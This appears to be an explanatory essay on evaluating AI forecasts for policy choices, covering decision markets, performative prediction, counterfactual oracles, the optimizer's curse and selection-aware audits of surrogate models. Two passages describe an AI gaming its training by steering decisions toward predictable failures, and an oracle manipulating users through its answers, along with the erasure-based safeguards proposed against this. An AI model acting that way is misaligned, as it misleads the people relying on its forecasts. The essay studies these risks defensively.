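Random choice with known odds lets analysts correct for common causes that nobody has thought of. Suppose the councils of the 200 cities draw lots, with announced odds of adopting of 20% where trade is weak and 60% where it is strong. Analysts then weight each adopting city by one divided by its odds, so each of the 20 weak-trade cities counts five times and each of the 60 strong-trade cities counts one and two-thirds times. If 14 of the weak-trade adopters and 12 of the strong-trade adopters have falls, the weighted number of falls is 14 × 5 + 12 × 1⅔ = 90 out of a weighted total of 200. This gives the causal figure of 45%. To calculate the weights, analysts need only the odds, and don't have to know about the state of trade or the departing employers.

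The same trick also solves the problem of keeping forecasters honest. In a *prediction market*, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a forecast. A *decision market* runs such a market for each option and uses a decision rule to turn the forecasts into a choice. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that under the obvious rule, choosing the option with the best forecast, no way of scoring the forecasts always rewards honesty.

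An expert who is scored only on the forecast for the chosen design can benefit from lying about the others. Suppose an expert thinks that takings have a 50% chance of falling under design D and a 90% chance under design B. The council will adopt whichever design has the lower forecast, then penalise the expert by the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and what happened (1 if takings fell, 0 if not). If the expert gives honest forecasts, the council adopts D and the expected penalty is 0.25. If the expert instead claims a 95% chance of takings falling under D, but still gives an honest 90% for B, the council adopts B and the expected penalty is only 0.09. The council ends up with the worse design, and it cannot penalise the lie because it never sees what would have happened under D.

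Chen and Kash studied this problem in 2011. In their model, as *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (2012) sets it out, the decision-maker commits in advance to a rule that gives each option some probability, depending on the forecasts. Say the council adopts the design with the better forecast 99% of the time and the other one 1% of the time, and divides each penalty by the probability of the choice that led to it. If option $a$ has probability $D_a$ and its forecast has expected Brier score $L_a$, the expert's expected penalty is

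$$\sum_a D_a \times \frac{L_a}{D_a} = \sum_a L_a.$$

The probabilities cancel, so each forecast counts fully, whichever design the council prefers. The expert's average penalty is now 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34 for honest forecasts and about 0.54 for the lie about D.

The council must follow the lottery's result, even though one time in a hundred this means adopting a design that everyone expects to be worse. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) notes that lowering this probability makes payments vary wildly and exposes the decision-maker to large possible losses. In the example, at £100 a point, the expert usually pays about £25, but the penalty is £8,100 if the lottery picks B and takings then don't fall. If the council instead paid rewards for accuracy, its own payments would be multiplied in the same way.

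*Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (2021) calls the required lottery a hurdle for real decisions, such as those about construction projects and loans. For loans, it finds that uncertainty during the reporting stage can replace the lottery, so a lender can simply choose the borrowers with the best forecasts. A single city choosing a single charge is in a harder position. It could perhaps draw lots between two designs that looked about equally good, because it would lose little either way, but it could not sensibly do so between a good design and a terrible one.

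The honesty problem can arise without a greedy expert. If a developer trains an AI system only on scores from adopted options, training rewards any forecasts that lead to a low average penalty, including those that steer the council towards options that will predictably fail.

### How well AI handles conditions

AI models have become very good at forecasting ordinary questions about future events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* puts the best of them level with people who have outstanding forecasting records. They may not do as well on conditional questions. According to Alexander, the institute tested this around late 2025, and models did significantly worse when a question contained an "if", seeming not to fully understand the idea. The researchers he spoke to expected gradual improvement. They thought current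 models were still worse than top human forecasters at conditional questions, but would not guess whether the models beat an average smart person. Alexander's account is second-hand and gives no figures, and the institute is preparing a better test.

An older result from the institute points the same way. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, asked models about pairs of events, such as a record stock market and a recession, and wanted a probability for each of the four combinations. Anyone who can answer that can also give a conditional forecast, since

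$$P(Y \mid A) = \frac{P(Y \text{ and } A)}{P(A)}.$$

On single events, the best model's Brier score was 0.026 worse than the expert forecasters' score. When paired questions were included, the gap grew to 0.054. The experts never answered the paired questions, so Karger and colleagues multiplied the experts' forecasts for the single events as if the events were independent. This should understate how well people would do, so the models' weakness on paired questions was real in 2024, but those models are now several generations old.

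FutureSearch tries to avoid confounding by prompting the model to imagine being in the room with the person deciding. The model forecasts the outcome of each alternative as a separate hypothetical, and allows for other people's reactions. The company says this yields causal forecasts when one specific person is deciding, that person supplies the context, the decision is soon, and it is hard to reverse. Each condition removes a reason to speculate about how the decision came about. A foundation's decision on a grant fits these conditions well. The congestion charge does not, because a whole council decides and can repeal the charge next year. The company also does not claim to have fixed the confounding in its own example about the AI law.

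The evidence for the method is thin. FutureSearch has tested its forecaster on ordinary questions, but its only evidence for causal forecasts is an impression that the model reasons as well as a great human adviser. Still, the post usefully points out that the effect of a donation can be defined to include or exclude other donors who follow the first one's lead, and that both versions are legitimate causal questions. For the council, $\operatorname{do}(A)$ is similarly vague until someone specifies whether the money from the charge goes into buses.

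### Replaying a game with one change

Causal forecasts are hard to score because a city either has the charge or does not, whereas a computer game can be run both with and without a change. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a free strategy game in which rival civilisations found cities, develop technologies and fight wars. The computer plays all sides. At turn 60, the forecaster receives a report of about 300 lines on the state of the game and answers questions about turns 90 to 270, such as whether one civilisation will have more than 25 cities by turn 240.

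The game allows three kinds of forecast. An ordinary forecast is about what happens when the game continues. For a conditional forecast, researchers could run many games and look at those where, say, the civilisation became a republic. A civilisation normally has to develop the right technology first, so republics would tend to be more advanced, much as cities with charges tended to have strong trade. For a causal forecast, researchers copy the saved game, switch the government to a republic, change nothing else and play on.

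Lee and colleagues tested nine models on two such changes, a switch to a republic and a gift of 500 gold. They scored each model's original forecast and the one it gave after it was told of the change, both against the changed game. Every model's score improved on average, by 0.029 to 0.057 for the republic and 0.013 to 0.062 for the gold. These gains are small compared with the models' average Brier scores on ordinary yes-or-no questions in the game, which ranged from 0.220 to 0.313.

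A control run makes the result harder to interpret. Claude Opus 4.5, which was not one of the nine, scored 0.169 with no condition and 0.165 with an empty one. With the real switch to a republic, its score rose to 0.360, much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering 50% every time. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that models respond to the content of the change and not just to the word "if". That seems right, but in this run responding to the content made the forecasts much worse. The paper doesn't explain why this run differs so much from the main results.

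The benchmark also has not yet measured how much models confuse conditional and causal forecasts. That would require the collection of naturally occurring republics, which is not part of the release. It would also require a different score, because a forecast for the changed game can improve even if the model badly misjudges how much difference the change makes. Researchers would have to compare the predicted difference with the actual one and average over many replays, since luck in one battle can outweigh the effect of a new government. Lee and colleagues propose such repeated runs as a next step.

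It is unclear how well a good result in the game would apply to a real city. Alexander admits that real forecasting is harder, but sees no obvious reason why the drop in accuracy from ordinary to conditional to causal questions should differ between the game and the world. There is a little evidence that the game is a good test of forecasting in general, though none of it concerns causal questions. Across 30 models, scores on the game's ordinary questions had a correlation of 0.43 with scores on real-world questions. The correlation was 0.63 for forecasts 30 turns ahead but only 0.17 at 150 turns, and the latter could easily be chance.

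The drop is likely to be larger in real life. The game's report lists the treasury, cities, technologies and past events of every civilisation, so it includes most common causes. In a real city, the most dangerous common causes are the ones nobody wrote down, like the employer about to leave. Freeciv's rules are also fixed, and Lee and colleagues warn that skill may not transfer to worlds with opponents who adapt as people do. A law's side effects often come from people adapting to it. I therefore expect the game to be more useful for ruling models out than for approving them.

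The game is already useful for studying bad outcomes, because researchers can run it until plenty of them occur. A companion analysis checked how often a civilisation's treasury ended up below the forecaster's 10th percentile. This should happen one time in ten, but for the most distant turns it happened about half the time. Such percentiles would badly mislead a council that used them to rank designs by their possible harm.

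### Forecasts that change what they predict

Publishing a forecast is also an action that people respond to, and Merton noted that some predictions defeat themselves this way. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats using a predictive model as a causal intervention that affects outcomes through the predictions people see. The council's forecast for takings therefore depends on two interventions, the charge and the announcement of the forecast.

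Suppose takings would fall by 2% if nobody published a forecast. When the council publishes one, nervous shopkeepers cut their opening hours, and takings fall by an additional half of the predicted fall. A forecast of 2% therefore produces a fall of 3%. The analysts revise the forecast to 3%, and the fall becomes 3.5%. With further revisions, the figures settle at 4%, where the forecast matches the result but has caused half of the fall. Perdomo and colleagues gave a mathematical account of such *performative prediction* in 2020. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) summarises their term for the point where the figures settle, *performative stability*.

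When a forecast influences what happens, several different forecasts can each match the outcome they produce, and accuracy is a poor way to choose between them. Suppose the shopkeepers on a street believe whatever the council predicts. They all stay if it predicts that no shops will close, all leave if it predicts that every shop will close, and half leave if it gives each shop a 50% chance of closing. All three forecasts are calibrated. The 50% forecast has the worst Brier score, 0.25, while the other two score a perfect zero, although one of them emptied the street. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves more generally that a predictor can be calibrated on the outcomes it influences and still have the highest possible *performative risk*, which is its average error on those outcomes.

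*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* objects to searching for resting points, arguing that predictions in use always change the world and institutions have to keep responding. That is sensible advice for the council on what to do after publication, but it doesn't explain how to score a forecast that helped bring about its own result.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

An *oracle* is an AI system that can only answer questions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (2017), Armstrong and O'Rourke worried that a capable oracle would manipulate its users through its answers. They proposed a *counterfactual oracle*, which chooses each answer as if nobody would ever read it.

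*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes the mechanism. A separate part of the system occasionally triggers an *erasure event*, which hides the oracle's answer from the users. The developer scores the oracle only on these hidden answers. The oracle has no information about whether anyone will see its answer, so its best policy is always to predict what would happen if nobody did. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that this removes the incentive to make self-fulfilling prophecies, because nothing that happens after people read an answer affects the reward.

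This suits warnings, because the oracle's score doesn't drop if its forecast leads the council to prevent a traffic jam. An oracle also could no longer earn a perfect score in the street of trusting shopkeepers by making a forecast that empties the street.

Only hidden answers are scored, so if the system hides 1% of its answers, collecting 500 scores takes 50,000 questions. Each hidden answer also leaves someone to decide without the forecast. Hiding more answers would provide more scores but make the oracle less useful. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a variant that hides answers only inside the world model the system uses for planning. Users would then see every answer, but the answers would be only as good as that model.

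Confounding also returns when the system hides its answer, because the council then chooses a design based on what it already knows, including the state of trade. A fair test of causal forecasts would need the council to choose a design at random in those cases. With ten designs on the shortlist and 1% of answers hidden, each design would get a score about once in a thousand decisions, which is more decisions about congestion charges than any council makes.

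Armstrong and O'Rourke's second design, the *low-bandwidth oracle*, limits how much information an answer can carry. The council might let the oracle answer only with the name of one of its ten designs, which leaves little room for persuasive wording. But the council would then get only a recommendation, without the size or probability of any side effect.

Hiding forecasts is more practical when one decision produces many outcomes. If the system forecasts traffic on 1,000 streets, the council could pick 100 at random, seal those forecasts until the end of the trial and score the system on them alone. It would have 100 scores within six months, and residents could not react to the sealed forecasts. They could still react to the published forecast for the next street, so sealing whole neighbourhoods would work better.

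## Why the best-looking candidate disappoints, and how to audit for it

Sealed forecasts for 100 random streets would show how well the system predicts a typical street. But the council will adopt the design with the best predicted score, and that score is usually better than the design's actual result.

### How choosing the winner creates a bias

Suppose the surrogate predicts that design $i$ will save $\hat s_i = s_i + e_i$ minutes per journey, where $s_i$ is the real saving and the error $e_i$ averages zero. Each forecast, taken alone, is unbiased. The council adopts design $w$, the one with the highest prediction. Then

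$$\mathbb{E}[\hat s_w] = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_i \hat s_i\Big] \;\ge\; \max_i s_i \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}[s_w].$$

The first inequality holds because the highest prediction is never below the prediction for the truly best design, and that prediction is right on average. The second holds because no choice can save more than the best design does. So the chosen design's predicted saving is higher on average than its real saving, unless the truly best design is chosen every time. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this bias. A design can score highly because it is good or because its error is favourable, so picking the highest score selects for both.

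The bias is largest when the candidates are equally good, because then only the errors separate them. In that case, the winner is overrated by the average size of the largest of $N$ errors. The figures below assume independent, normally distributed errors of 0.1 SD, which is one minute of journey time in the invented city.

| Equally good candidates | Winner overrated by | In minutes |
|---|---|---|
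| 3 | 0.08 SD | 0.8 |
| 10 | 0.15 SD | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.32 SD | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.49 SD | 4.9 |

If each of the council's 1,000 designs would really save 2 minutes, the winner would appear to save 5.2. The council would lose nothing by choosing it over the other 999. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post from Columbia University's statisticians, points out that the choice can be sound even though the estimate of its value is too optimistic. But the estimate does harm if the council uses it to decide which side effects to accept. The council might accept a loss of £300 a week per shop in return for 5.2 minutes and get only 2.

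Real differences between the candidates reduce the bias, though by less than Smith and Winkler first reported. Their 2006 paper simulated three options with evenly spaced true values. With a gap equal to one standard deviation of the error, it put the expected disappointment at 0.22 of that standard deviation. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”* (2007) fixed a mistake in the simulation and raised the figure to 0.54. At that spacing, the best option gets the highest score 73% of the time, but the winning score is still too high on average.

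Ma and Zhao (2026), in *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?*, give bounds for any number of candidates. If the errors have standard deviation $\sigma$, the expected overrating of the winner is at most

$$2\sigma\sqrt{\ln N},$$

and when the candidates are equally good it is at least

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{e}\right)\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\tfrac{1}{N}\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(1-1/N)$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds one time in $N$. For 1,000 candidates and an error of 0.1 SD, the bounds are 0.53 and 0.20 SD, on either side of the 0.32 in the table.

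The upper bound assumes that the error for every candidate averages zero and that large errors are no more common than in a normal distribution. The lower bound also assumes that the errors are normal and independent. Correlated errors usually make the bias smaller. For example, a thousand designs that differ by a few pence share most of their errors, so the search has far fewer than a thousand independent chances of a lucky error.

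The upper bound rises by only 41% when the search grows from 1,000 candidates to a million, but it applies only if the errors average zero everywhere. A surrogate that consistently overrates unusual designs violates this condition and can overrate the winner by much more than the bound.

### Shrinking the scores

Smith and Winkler proposed a Bayesian correction, which they describe as disciplined scepticism. The analysts first state what they would expect of a design before seeing its prediction. They then move each prediction part of the way back towards that expectation. If real savings vary around a mean of $m$ minutes with standard deviation $v$, and everything is normally distributed, the *shrunk* forecast is

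$$\tilde s_i = m + \frac{v^2}{v^2+\sigma^2}\,(\hat s_i - m).$$

Suppose real savings average 2 minutes, and $v$ and $\sigma$ are both 1 minute. The highest of 1,000 independent predictions will be about 6.6 minutes. The fraction in the formula is one half, so the shrunk forecast is 4.3 minutes, which is what the winner will actually save on average.

The shrunk forecast escapes the bias because it already answers the right question, namely how much a design saves on average given what the surrogate predicted. Which design wins depends only on the predictions. Once the analysts have taken the predictions into account, learning that a design won tells them nothing more about it:

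$$\mathbb{E}[s_w \mid \hat s_1, \dots, \hat s_N] = \tilde s_w.$$

If every prediction has the same error, shrinking changes the predicted savings but not the ranking. If some predictions are much less certain than others, shrinking can also change which design ranks first. Suppose the surrogate predicts a saving of 7 minutes for an unusual design, with an error of 2 minutes, and 5 minutes for a familiar one, with an error of half a minute. The first prediction shrinks to 3.0 minutes and the second to 4.4, so the council should prefer the familiar design.

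A *hierarchical* model estimates the prior from the candidates themselves. In the example, the predictions have a variance of 2. The errors account for 1 of that, so the real savings must account for the other 1. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) applies such a model to experiments and lets the amount of shrinkage vary between them. Experiments need the correction because their results also contain errors. If the council tries five designs on the streets and announces the best result, that result probably overstates the design's effect too.

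These calculations depend on knowing $\sigma$, the size of the surrogate's errors, which a search makes harder to estimate. Analysts typically estimate $\sigma$ by checking the surrogate on designs similar to the ones it learned from, but the search moves towards unusual designs, where the errors may be larger. Suppose $\sigma$ is 2 minutes for those designs, while the analysts still assume 1. The best of 1,000 predictions is then about 9.2 minutes. The analysts keep half of its distance above the average design, which gives a forecast of 5.6 minutes. They should keep only one fifth, because the design really saves about 3.4. Even after shrinkage, the forecast is 2.2 minutes too high, nearly as large an error as the 2.3 minutes in the raw forecast when $\sigma$ really was 1.

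*Boosting Offline Optimizers with Surrogate Sensitivity* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) explains that a surrogate's predictions can become highly erratic outside its training data and lead the search to poor candidates. Many earlier remedies train the surrogate to give lower scores to unfamiliar designs. Dao and colleagues instead penalise a surrogate during training if small changes to its internal parameters would change its predictions a lot. They report better designs on a range of benchmark problems. Both approaches make the surrogate more cautious, but neither gives the council an estimate of how far off the winning forecast is.

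### The same bias in predicted harm

For the same reason, a council that picks the design with the smallest predicted loss of takings should expect the shops to lose more than predicted. Limits and filters have a related problem, even when the filter is equally accurate everywhere.

Suppose a filter catches 90% of harmful options and passes 90% of safe ones. The council first applies it to 1,000 options of all kinds, 20% of which are harmful, and then to 1,000 options with a high predicted benefit, 60% of which are harmful.

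| | All options | High-benefit options |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, before the filter | 200 | 600 |
| Safe, before the filter | 800 | 400 |
| Harmful options that pass | 20 | 60 |
| Safe options that pass | 720 | 360 |
| Harmful share of those that pass | 2.7% | 14.3% |

The high-benefit group could easily contain a larger share of harmful options, because benefits and harms often share a cause. A high congestion charge clears the roads but also keeps shoppers away. A molecule that destroys bacterial cells may do so by a mechanism that also destroys human ones. To bring the harmful share of the high-benefit options that pass the filter back down to 2.7%, the filter would have to catch about 98% of the harmful ones.

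The filter's accuracy would probably fall as well, because a search selects harmful options that the filter misses. If the filter caught only 70% of the harmful options in the high-benefit group, a third of the options that passed from that group would be harmful. The council therefore needs the filter's accuracy on the options it might adopt, even if the developer's figure for ordinary options is correct.

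### Wings that returned no score

A filter can also get worse at recognising designs that the true evaluation cannot score. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied this with aircraft wings in *WingBench*. A learned surrogate predicts a wing's lift-to-drag ratio in about a second. The true evaluation simulates the airflow and takes about 30 processor-hours. It must first build a *mesh*, a grid of small cells around the wing, and then computes the flow at three speeds. Each search can use up to 4,096 surrogate predictions and 32 simulations.

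Of 6,629 requested simulations, 4,009 returned no score. In 2,173 cases the meshing program stopped without a usable mesh, and in 557 it rejected the shape. The airflow simulation ran out of time or hit an error in another 1,251, and the remaining 28 failed in other ways. The surrogate was trained only on simulations that worked, so it often predicted excellent scores for wings that the simulation could not handle.

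One method in the study, close to the simplest use of a surrogate, searched with the 4,096 predictions and then simulated the 32 highest-scoring distinct designs from a saved list. In ten runs on the task with the lowest lift, none of the designs it chose returned a score. In the other two tasks, 26% and 37% did. A second method learned from each failure but could only reorder its list, and it did no better. A third used the failures to change which new wings it generated. In each of the other two tasks, 77% of its choices returned a score, but only 4% did in the low-lift task.

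Predicting the failures did not work well. Yang and colleagues trained three standard classifiers on 4,544 earlier designs. In cross-validation on those designs, the classifiers distinguished failures from successes with an AUC of 0.65 to 0.71. On 3,840 wings that optimizers had proposed, the AUC ranged from 0.41 to 0.75, depending on the task and the classifier. In the low-lift task, all three did about as well as guessing or worse.

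Averaging only the successful tests would hide most of this. In the middle task, the plain method's working wings averaged 33.2, slightly better than the 33.0 for the method that changed its proposals. But the plain method produced a working wing in four of ten searches, while the other method did so in all ten.

A wing with a missing score might still be able to fly. When Yang and colleagues tried a finer mesh on 1,913 failed shapes, 605 of them produced a usable mesh, and a faster computer would have let some of the timed-out simulations finish. The 6,629 requests also include repeats of the same wing. The study is therefore better evidence about how a testing process behaves than about aerodynamics. A test that works on ordinary candidates may fail on the ones a search selects, and a council could have the same problem if its traffic simulation had only ever handled flat charges.

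### GNoME and A-Lab

Materials scientists have publicly disputed claims of this kind. GNoME, a system from Google DeepMind, screened millions of candidate crystals by their predicted stability. Researchers at A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, then reported making dozens of new compounds within weeks. According to Ma and Zhao, independent researchers re-examined the evidence and concluded that most of the claimed new compounds were misidentified or already known.

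Ma and Zhao treat the case as a warning about surrogates, and note that the correction came from experts who checked the top picks, not from a better accuracy score. That is fair, but they summarise the dispute in one sentence and leave out the original teams' reply, so we can't tell from their account who was right.

The two criticisms also involve problems other than an overrated prediction. If the laboratory misidentified a compound, the test was at fault, whatever the surrogate had predicted. If the compound was already known, the prediction may have been correct, and the mistake was to call the compound new. The optimizer's curse may also have contributed, but these criticisms don't show that it did. The case does show that a laboratory result counts as a true evaluation only if the laboratory's interpretation of it can be trusted.

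### Predictions may propose, but only tests certify

As a remedy, Ma and Zhao first distinguish proposing (deciding which candidate to try next) from certifying (rejecting a candidate for good, stopping the search or reporting a result). A search may use predictions of any quality to propose, but only true evaluations to certify.

They prove that this rule is enough for safety under their model of a search. If the certificates are based on valid confidence intervals from true evaluations, even a surrogate designed to mislead can only waste tests. It can't raise the chance of a wrong certificate above the error rate the analysts chose.

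They also show what can go wrong without the rule. In their example, two designs really save 0 and 4 minutes, but a surrogate predicts 4 and 0. The system adds these predictions to its data as though they were measurements. Each round adds another prediction that agrees perfectly with the last, so the intervals narrow until the system certifies the useless design without running a single test. The example is extreme, but developers do feed predictions back into training data, and many agreeing predictions can be mistaken for evidence.

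A milder version appeared in their experiments, where the candidates were settings for a machine-learning program and the true evaluation was to train the program. One search relied on a surrogate fitted only to settings from the worse half. It reported a score of 0.43 for its chosen settings, but their true score was 0.34. When every recommendation had to be based on real tests, the same surrogate slowed the search for most of the budget but didn't inflate the result. Under the same rule, a search using a better surrogate reached the target quality after 94 tests, compared with 204 for random search.

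### Auditing the designs that the model selects

Testing every candidate a surrogate proposes would be safe but expensive. Analysts who want to test fewer have to check the surrogate itself, and the usual check can miss the problem.

Suppose a surrogate badly overrates 1% of designs, and those designs get the highest scores. A check on random designs will find that about 1% are overrated. But a search that scores 100 designs and takes the highest-scoring one will pick an overrated design whenever the 100 include any, which happens $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$ of the time.

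A random check can reveal little about how well a surrogate will choose candidates. Two of Ma and Zhao's surrogates used the same method and the same kind of training data. In random checks, the first overrated 24.7% of candidates and the second 25.2%. But when each was used to choose from 1,000 candidates, the first never chose an overrated one and the second always did.

A *selection-aware audit* tests the surrogate on the candidates it was used to select. In the congestion-charge city, with the traffic simulation as the true evaluation, the audit would work as follows.

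1. *Draw a pool.* The system generates 100 designs in exactly the way it will when the council uses it.
2. *Let the model choose.* The surrogate scores all 100 and picks its favourite.
3. *Test the choice.* Analysts simulate that one design and record the minutes it saves.
4. *Repeat.* They do this 120 times, with a new pool each time.
5. *Set a floor.* They sort the 120 results and take the 12th lowest. If that is 3.1 minutes, they can say with 95% confidence that at most 20% of future choices will save less than 3.1 minutes.
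6. *Renew.* They run the audit again after anyone retrains the surrogate, changes how the system generates designs or changes what the council wants to measure.

The floor in step 5 holds even if the surrogate is poor. A poor surrogate selects poor designs during the audit, so the floor is low and the council knows not to expect much. The guarantee does depend on future pools resembling those in the audit, which is why step 6 matters.

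The audit also needs far fewer tests than a random check. If analysts run about 300 audit rounds and find no failures, they can show that no more than 1% of the choices from pools of 100 are badly overrated. To reach the same conclusion by testing random designs, they would have to show that no more than about 0.01% of all designs are badly overrated, which takes about 30,000 tests.

Well-calibrated intervals don't replace a selection-aware audit. Ma and Zhao used 120 tests of random candidates to set a lower bound for each surrogate's predictions, allowing the real value to fall below it about 20% of the time. On new random candidates, the bound failed 12% to 23% of the time, as intended. On the candidates that the surrogates selected, it failed up to 99% of the time. Bounds from the selection-aware audit, which used the same number of tests, failed at most 15% of the time.

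### How well the audit predicts good choices

Ma and Zhao also compared two measures of surrogate quality. The usual one is *R squared*, the share of the variation in true values that the predictions account for. For their own measure, they let the surrogate choose a candidate from a pool, drew another at random, tested both, and counted how often the random one was clearly better. They applied both measures to 432 surrogates and checked how closely each tracked *regret*, the gap between the surrogate's choice and the best candidate in its pool.

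| Candidates | Audit, many rounds | Audit, 120 rounds | R squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,152 settings for one learning program | 0.96 to 0.99 | 0.90 to 0.94 | 0.76 to 0.80 |
| 576 settings for another | 0.89 | 0.81 to 0.83 | 0.59 to 0.64 |
| 15,625 neural-network designs | 0.96 to 0.97 | 0.80 to 0.90 | 0.33 to 0.38 |

The figures are rank correlations, where 1 means the measure put the surrogates in exactly the right order. R squared did reasonably well on the first set of candidates and badly on the last, and a user could not have told which case applied from the R squared values alone.

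The correlations in the column for many rounds are less impressive than they look, because with thousands of rounds the audit comes close to measuring regret directly, so a high correlation is almost guaranteed. Ma and Zhao admit this. The column for 120 rounds is the fairer comparison, and the audit still beat R squared there in all six conditions they tested.

Renewing the audit also worked. Ma and Zhao audited 12 surrogates on one image-recognition task, then used them to choose network designs for two harder ones. All 24 renewed floors held, and each renewal took 120 tests, as many as the original audit. In another test, they mixed more and more weak designs into the pools without renewing the audit. The old floors became less reliable only gradually, failing at most 27% of the time instead of the permitted 20%. That is less alarming than the theory would suggest, but a user can't know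 how far the pools have drifted without running some new tests.

### What the audit saves

Ma and Zhao measured the saving on the neural-network designs, where the aim was to find designs in the top 1%. Random search needs about 100 tests to find one. A surrogate that picked the best of 100 candidates found one about every four tests, a saving of 25 times. That figure leaves out the 200 tests used to train the surrogate and the 120 used to audit it. With those included, the cost per good design is about

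$$4 + \frac{320}{T}$$

tests, where $T$ is the number of good designs the user wants. For 100 designs the saving falls to 14 times, for 25 it is 6 times, and the method breaks even at about 4. Someone who wants a single good design would need about 324 tests, more than three times as many as random search. The comparison also flatters the surrogate somewhat, because there are better ways to search without one than picking candidates at random.

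Ma and Zhao prove that predictions don't reduce the testing needed to certify the best option on a fixed list when testing one option gives no information about the others. Every option needs its own evidence. In one experiment, certifying a nearly best choice from 1,152 settings took an average of 480,555 noisy tests, whereas a recommendation without a certificate took 340. Much of the testing for certification went into separating near-ties, which may not be worth resolving. A council that can't tell whether design B or design D is better by ten seconds could choose the one that is cheaper to run.

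The choice of candidates for training tests also matters. In simulated problems, testing only the candidates that the surrogate already rated highly took 1,800 training tests to reach a given guarantee, while testing candidates at random took 600. Once a surrogate has failed an audit, though, it is better to start with the candidates it rates highest. Correcting its highest predictions first repaired it within 530 tests, while correcting random ones failed to repair it within 6,400.

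The proofs are general, but the experiments are narrow: in each one, the true evaluation was either a table of results Ma and Zhao already had or an invented landscape. None involved tests in a laboratory, on patients or on a street. Ma and Zhao hadn't yet released the experiment code when they published, so other researchers will have to wait to check the numbers.

### Can anyone audit a policy this way?

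Ma and Zhao extend their results to what they call policies, but these are controllers that can repeat the same task, with each run independent of the last. A city can't test a congestion charge this way. An audit with 120 six-month trials, one after another, would take a single city 60 years, and the results wouldn't be independent because each trial would change the city for the next.

Running the trials in many cities at once would solve the time problem. But the cities would have to resemble those that later use the system, and each would need a comparison without the charge. A national government might manage ten such trials. If none of the ten chosen designs disappointed, the government could be 95% confident only that the true rate of disappointment is below 26%.

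| Trials with no disappointment | Highest rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |

Noise in the trials weakens the guarantee further. Ma and Zhao show that analysts can allow for it by lowering the floor by $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1/\rho)}$, where $\sigma$ is now the standard deviation of a trial's measurement error and $\rho$ is 0.05 for the audit described above. If the error in measuring the saving in journey time has a standard deviation of one minute, the floor drops by 2.4 minutes, from 3.1 to 0.7, and the share of choices that may fall below it rises from 20% to 25%.

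Side effects make the audit even more demanding. The analysts can measure several on each chosen design, so they don't need separate trials for each. But if the guarantee allows each of five effects to break its limit 20% of the time, at least one could break its limit every time. To keep the combined rate to 20%, the analysts would have to allow only 4% for each effect, which takes at least 600 rounds. Even 4% would be far too high for a side effect that could kill people.

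The council can still audit its surrogate against the traffic simulation. At a day per run, 120 rounds take four months on one computer, or less on several. This makes sense for a transport ministry that will use the same surrogate for dozens of cities, provided that it includes those cities in the audit. For one city choosing one charge, simulating the surrogate's top 20 designs without certifying the surrogate would take less computing. Either way, the search can exploit the simulation's own mistakes. If the simulation leaves out drivers who park just outside the zone and walk in, it will overrate every design that encourages them to do so, and 120 runs of the same simulation won't reveal the error.

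Analysts could also run a rougher check using past policies. They could take ten cities that introduced different charges, hide the results, and ask the system to forecast them and pick the charge that worked best. Because the audit tests the system on its selections, they would compare the forecast with the result only for the city it chose. But 30 cities make only three separate pools of ten, and a charge may seem to have worked best only because its city had the strongest trade.

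The rule about proposing and certifying applies here much better than the audit does, because the rule needs no minimum number of trials. The council can use the surrogate to choose which designs to simulate, and the simulation to choose which one to try on the streets. When it reports how the charge affects journeys and shops, it can use only what it measured on the streets. If it tried a single design, chosen beforehand, the optimizer's curse doesn't bias the measured saving, but the council still needs a comparison with what would have happened without the charge.

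## Testing forecasts against known outcomes

Few cities will run enough trials of congestion charges to audit an AI system's forecasts properly. But the system can make hundreds of forecasts about near-term events, such as whether traffic will rise on a particular street, and analysts can score each one once the outcome is known. This track record is the easiest evidence to gather about a forecaster, human or AI, but it is also easy to overestimate how much it shows.

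### The Brier score and its parts

The usual measure is the Brier score, the squared-error penalty that the council charged its expert, averaged over all forecasts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i-y_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability and $y_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Suppose a system gives a 90% chance that traffic will rise on a certain lane, a 60% chance that a bus route will get faster, and a 20% chance that a car park will close. Traffic rises, the bus gets no faster and the car park stays open. The penalties are 0.1² = 0.01, 0.6² = 0.36 and 0.2² = 0.04, so the score is 0.41/3, or about 0.14, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

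Three forecasts provide almost no evidence of a forecaster's accuracy, and even 16 are few. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) scores the firm's forecasters on 16 American elections, including one in Alaska where counting was unfinished. Their score would be 0.086 if the Democrat won there and 0.108 if the Republican did. That difference of 0.022 from one race is larger than the firm's lead over the prediction market Polymarket, which would be 0.015 if the Democrat won. Comparing the two forecasters still has some value because an upset hurts both, but either score on its own depends heavily on luck.

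With more forecasts, analysts can see what contributes to a score. Suppose the system forecasts whether traffic will rise on each of 100 streets, and traffic rises on 30 of them.

| Stated chance | Streets | Traffic rose on | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 14 | 70% |
| 10% | 80 | 16 | 20% |

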